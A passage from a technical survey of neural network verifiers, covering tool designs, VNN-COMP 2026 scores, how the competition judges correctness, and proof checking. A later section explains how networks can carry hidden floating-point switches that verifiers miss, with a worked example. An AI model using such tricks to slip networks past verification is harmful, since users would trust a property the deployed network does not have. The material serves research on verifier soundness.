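Marabou 2.0 also comes from the SMT tradition but relies more on its arithmetic solver. For each subproblem, it first propagates linear bounds. If these don't close the subproblem, DeepSoI tries to remove the remaining ReLU violations. Marabou therefore keeps searching for a counterexample inside each subproblem, whereas the common pipeline runs its attack only at the start. If the solver finds neither a counterexample nor a contradiction, Marabou splits another neuron.

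The version of Marabou by Elsaleh and colleagues runs its SAT solver between bounding and splitting. When a subproblem closes, Marabou stores the combination of states unless it already has a shorter one that covers the same case.

Their search keeps its subproblems on a stack, so it follows one branch to its end before returning to the others. This uses little memory and suits a CPU. α,β-CROWN instead needs many open subproblems at once to keep a GPU busy.

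### Vibecheck

Vibecheck combines more of these methods than most of its competitors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, created it over two months in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe the tool as "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI what they wanted instead of writing the code themselves.

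Vibecheck's components are familiar from the other tools. It propagates bounds, zonotopes and star sets, tunes the slopes of ReLU relaxations as α-CROWN does, and can pass a problem to Gurobi as a MILP. It splits with its own GPU branch-and-bound solver, which Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". Bak described its development in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the code is sound. For most benchmarks nobody knows the correct answers in advance, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

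Vibecheck's success also reflects favourable conditions for a coding agent. Many research groups had spent about a decade developing most of the methods it uses, and had published them, often with open-source code. The competition also supplies thousands of test problems in a standard format.

### The designs compared

The table shows how the eight tools combine the three techniques. "Set type" includes linear bounds, and the solver column leaves out software, such as MATLAB, that a tool needs in order to run but doesn't use as a solver.

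| Tool | Set type | Solver used | What it splits | Complete for which networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | Gurobi, for cuts and small networks | inputs or neurons | ReLU |
| nnenum | star sets, zonotopes, linear bounds | GLPK or Gurobi, for linear programs | neurons | ReLU |
| NNV | star sets, zonotopes | a linear programming solver | neurons | ReLU, with exact star sets |
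| PyRAT | zonotopes | none listed | inputs or neurons | ReLU |
| CORA | zonotopes | none listed | inputs and neurons | no claim in its competition entry |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds | SAT-style search, and Gurobi for linear programs | neurons | ReLU |
| Marabou 2.0 | linear bounds | its own simplex-based solver, or Gurobi | neurons | piecewise linear, including ReLU |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | Gurobi, for MILPs | not specified in its competition entry | no claim in its competition entry |

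The last column assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Vibecheck's MILP encoding could settle verification queries on any ReLU network under the same assumptions. For networks with sigmoids, softmax or products, several of these tools can still prove properties, but splitting no longer guarantees an answer.

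## What the tools can verify and how reliable their answers are

VNN-COMP 2026 is the broadest recent comparison of these tools. It is a good measure of how many questions they can settle within a few minutes each, but a weaker test of whether the answers are right, because the organisers check only counterexamples, not proofs.

### The 2026 competition

Each competition instance has a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. Ladner and colleagues ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams could choose 64 processor cores without a GPU, or fewer cores with one. Ten of the tools used a GPU.

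Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, with no bonus for speed. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and a tool with a negative total got 0. The highest possible score across all benchmarks was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
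| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
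| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on the SafeNLP sentence classifiers and eight on SoundnessBench, so it scored zero on both. Without the penalties for these answers, it would have scored about 1,866 points and placed third, ahead of PyRAT.

The benchmarks vary widely in how many instances they contain. SafeNLP, whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons, supplied 1,080 of the instances and 662 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 counterexamples. The raw counts, unlike the scaled scores, don't correct for this. α,β-CROWN's developers also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, which may matter too.

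In 2025 there were 16 regular benchmarks, and seven tools reached the final ranking. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN first that year too, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

### Network size and the number of inputs

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs can vary. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

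| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
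| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGGNet16, the network with 138 million parameters, has 18 properties to verify, which range from letting a single pixel change to letting all 150,528 pixel values change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in under 27 seconds each, but took more than 17 minutes for each of the other three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only those 15. The three slow ones are probably those in which many pixels vary.

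The size of the allowed change also matters. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves inside a room, and the network must still recognise an object. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

The vision transformers are small, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Their developers also replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unresolved when each pixel value could change by 1/255. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, whose weights are nearly all either −1 or 1.

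α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it failed to solve, 190 were robustness questions in five image benchmarks: the transformers, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA and Challenging Certified Training.

An extended track added 245 instances, some with the newer kinds of property that VNN-LIB 2.0 allows. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50 queries about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. α,β-CROWN also settled all 50 comparisons between pairs of ACAS Xu networks, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for the other four. PyRAT proved 40 and found none of the counterexamples.

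### What splitting adds

Comparing SuperSimple, the tool that never splits, with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but SuperSimple completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

These totals aren't a fair comparison, because SuperSimple solved nothing on eight of the benchmarks. On the other 16, it found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and 34% as many proofs. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, two artificial benchmarks for testing verifiers, account for 61 of the 80 counterexamples by which it fell short. On the remaining 14 benchmarks, it found 973 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 992. A plain attack therefore finds nearly all the counterexamples that the best tool finds, at least on networks not designed to resist it.

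The difference in proofs varies widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| SafeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| NN4Sys | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |

The zero on CIFAR-100 partly results from how the developers chose the instances. They removed every image that plain CROWN, one of SuperSimple's two bounding methods, could prove robust. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. Without these two benchmarks, SuperSimple has 41% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN.

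SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so it may also have run out of time on some of the larger networks. α,β-CROWN has cutting planes, an integer-programming solver and settings chosen for each benchmark, so not all of its lead comes from splitting. ACAS Xu is probably the best evidence of how much splitting helps, because its networks are so small that the lack of a GPU should hardly matter. On that benchmark, SuperSimple, which does not split, proved 39% of the true properties, and the best tools proved all of them.

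### Timeouts on certified networks

Verifiers can still time out on networks trained for provable robustness. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark comes from an experiment with six such networks. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and ε | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timeouts |
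|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Those queries alone took about 35 days of computing.

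The timeouts are frequent enough to obscure which network is more robust. In the first two rows, 66% of images are proved robust for the standard network and 60% for the wide one. If all the undecided images are in fact robust, the true figures are 72.6% and 74.6%, which would make the wide network the more robust of the two. Comparing training methods by the share of proved images may therefore partly measure how easy a network is to verify.

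The competition used 60 of these queries, ten per network. For each network, three had timed out in the original experiment, and three more had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With six hours for the whole set, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple proved none, though it found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN.

### Whether different tools solve different problems

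*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested whether the best verifier solves everything its rivals solve and more, as a ranking can suggest, for an earlier generation of tools. It ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image networks, which took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

One part of the study included 2,500 robustness questions about MNIST networks with ReLUs. At least one of five CPU tools solved 1,913 of them, but only 42 were solved by all five. One weak tool is enough to make the second number small. Three GPU tools overlapped more, with 2,308 solved by at least one and 948 by all three. König also looked at the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks. Running both would have been worthwhile because each solved many instances that the other did not.

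The 2026 results show less sign of this. On nearly every regular benchmark, no tool reported more proofs or more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck found one more counterexample on TinyImageNet. The other two exceptions, ACT on the vision transformers and SobolBox on cGAN, involve proofs that may be wrong. However, totals can hide differences between individual instances. Vibecheck's 125 proofs on CIFAR-100 may include some instances that are not among the 127 α,β-CROWN proved.

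### What the competition accepts as correct

In the competition's tables, "proved" means that a tool reported a proof and no other tool refuted it with a valid counterexample. A result can meet this definition without a sound proof. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the best samples, and reports a proof if none of the outputs it has seen comes close to breaking the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition gave it full points for 204 of them, including all 59 true properties in LinearizeNN.

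ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, typically after about a second. α,β-CROWN reported 123, and no other tool reported more than 111. An error seems more likely than a real advance, because ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100 and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark is also unlikely to expose a false proof, because its developers removed the instances for which their attack found a counterexample. They warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

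ACT's 200 answers also lowered the other tools' scores, because the organisers scale each benchmark by its best result. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points on the transformer benchmark and would have received 100 without ACT. That difference accounts for most of the points it missed in the whole regular track.

#### Borderline counterexamples

The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, ONNX Runtime, on a CPU. But the verifier and ONNX Runtime may round differently, so an output can violate the property in one and only just satisfy it in the other.

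Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting small violations of the constraints. In the two-neuron network, the property y ≤ 2 is true on the input square, but the point (1.00001, 0), slightly outside the square, gives y = 2.00002. With a tolerance on the input, this point could have counted as a counterexample while another tool received points for proving the property.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region. If the reference output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. For example, y is exactly 2 at (1, 1), so a tool that offers this point as a counterexample to y ≤ 2 gets full points, as does a tool that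 proves the property. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the reference software rounds as well.

#### Counting wrong answers

The count of 1,135 wrong answers in 2026 combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate gave 955 of the wrong answers, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. The published totals don't show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers or nnenum's 58 were false proofs.

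α,β-CROWN's single wrong answer was on a SoundnessBench instance. No tool produced a valid counterexample for that instance, so nothing could have refuted a proof. The mistake was therefore apparently a counterexample that failed the check.

On SAT ReLU, whose developer knows every answer in advance, SuperSimple gave all 14 of its wrong answers and CORA its only one.

### SoundnessBench

SoundnessBench also uses hidden counterexamples to test the verifiers themselves, but its networks look more like ordinary image classifiers, with about 1.7 million parameters and 12,000 inputs.

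The 2026 version has 60 instances. Several tools agreed on proofs for 14 of them. The others were much harder:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's attack found nearly all the counterexamples on ordinary networks but none of the hidden ones. It still gave no wrong answers, because it reports "unknown" when neither its attack nor its bounds succeed. α,β-CROWN usually needed 20 to 40 seconds to find a hidden counterexample. It solved six more instances than Vibecheck but scored lower on the benchmark, because the penalty for its one wrong answer equalled the points for 15 correct ones.

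The benchmark could be a stricter test than it was in 2026, when the organisers still relied on one tool's results to refute another's. Using the known answers is only a plan for future competitions.

### When rounding invalidates a proof

A proof can be correct for the mathematical network and still fail for the program that runs it. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer has 24 binary digits for each number. The whole number 2^24 + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2^24. As a result, the sum

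2^24 + 1 − 2^24,

computed from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit or exact arithmetic.

An attacker could exploit this in the two-neuron network by adding a third neuron that doesn't depend on the input,

t = ReLU(1 − (2^24 + 1 − 2^24)),

and changing the output to y + t. In exact arithmetic t is 0, so the output never exceeds 2 and a verifier can prove y + t ≤ 2.5. On a 32-bit computer t is 1, and the output reaches 3.

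Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built larger versions of this trick in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They inserted hidden switches into an MNIST classifier that was correct on 98.11% of test images. When a switch detected the chosen precision, the network changed its predictions and accuracy fell to 0.11%.

#### The order of addition

Many verifiers round outwards, which covers their own rounding errors but not necessarily those of the deployed network. For example, computing 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 2, with no rounding at any step. A verifier that adds in this order gets the interval [2, 2], even if it rounds outwards. If another computer starts with 2^24, adds the ones and then subtracts 2^24, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

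Users can't always control the order of addition, because hardware and software libraries rearrange sums to run faster. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this with a network whose switch responds to that order. On the same GPU with the same library, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

They tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on four such networks. All the verifiers caught the easiest of the three order-based switches, and four caught the second. None caught the third or the switch that detects precision. The third order-based switch is less worrying in practice, since it didn't activate in any of the environments they tried.

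#### Earlier attacks and possible remedies

An earlier attack by Jia and Rinard (2021) works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision. Another from the same year, by Zombori and colleagues, exploited rounding in the verifier's integer-programming solver. Their network fooled MIPVerify and two other tools that use optimisation, but not the versions of β-CROWN that Szász and colleagues tested. Current tools that pass some problems to the Gurobi solver may have the same weakness.

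All of these networks were deliberately constructed. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain weights like 2^24, and normal rounding errors should not change the result if there is a comfortable margin between the proved bound and the threshold. The risk is greater when the network comes from an untrusted source.

A full solution would have to verify the deployed computation itself. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed sum if it uses the same precision and adds the terms in the same fixed order. That order must therefore stay the same throughout deployment and be available to the verifier. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option because its rounding errors have known limits. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

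### Proofs that another program can check

A user doesn't have to trust a verifier's code if the verifier produces a checkable proof, as Marabou can. The checker doesn't need to search, because it only has to confirm that the final cases cover every possibility and that the listed constraints rule out a counterexample in each.

The main drawback is size, because the proof needs an entry for every final case. Marabou's proofs for ACAS Xu averaged about 13,000 final cases each, for networks with only 300 neurons. Removing unnecessary steps shrinks a proof, but the extra cases in a harder problem can enlarge it by much more. α,β-CROWN's 22-hour quadrotor proof went through 1.1 billion boxes. At 100 bytes per box, a complete record would take up 110 gigabytes.

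Linear bound propagation could in principle provide fairly compact proofs. Its bounds are valid for any permitted slopes and multipliers, so a verifier would only need to store the values it finally used. A checker could then repeat one backward pass per case in more careful arithmetic, without the tuning. It would also have to check the intervals for the hidden neurons.

Marabou's and NeuralSAT's developers have each published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

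Checking a proof doesn't solve the rounding problem. The proof of y + t ≤ 2.5 for the altered two-neuron network is correct in exact arithmetic, so a checker that uses exact arithmetic would accept it even though the deployed network would still output 3.

The same issue affects zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a property of its network without revealing the weights. These proofs use restricted arithmetic that loses even more precision than floating point. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) found in *Azkaban* that earlier protocols did not account for the resulting errors and could therefore certify false properties. Their system accounts for rounding in its interval analysis, and it produces fairness proofs up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier system.
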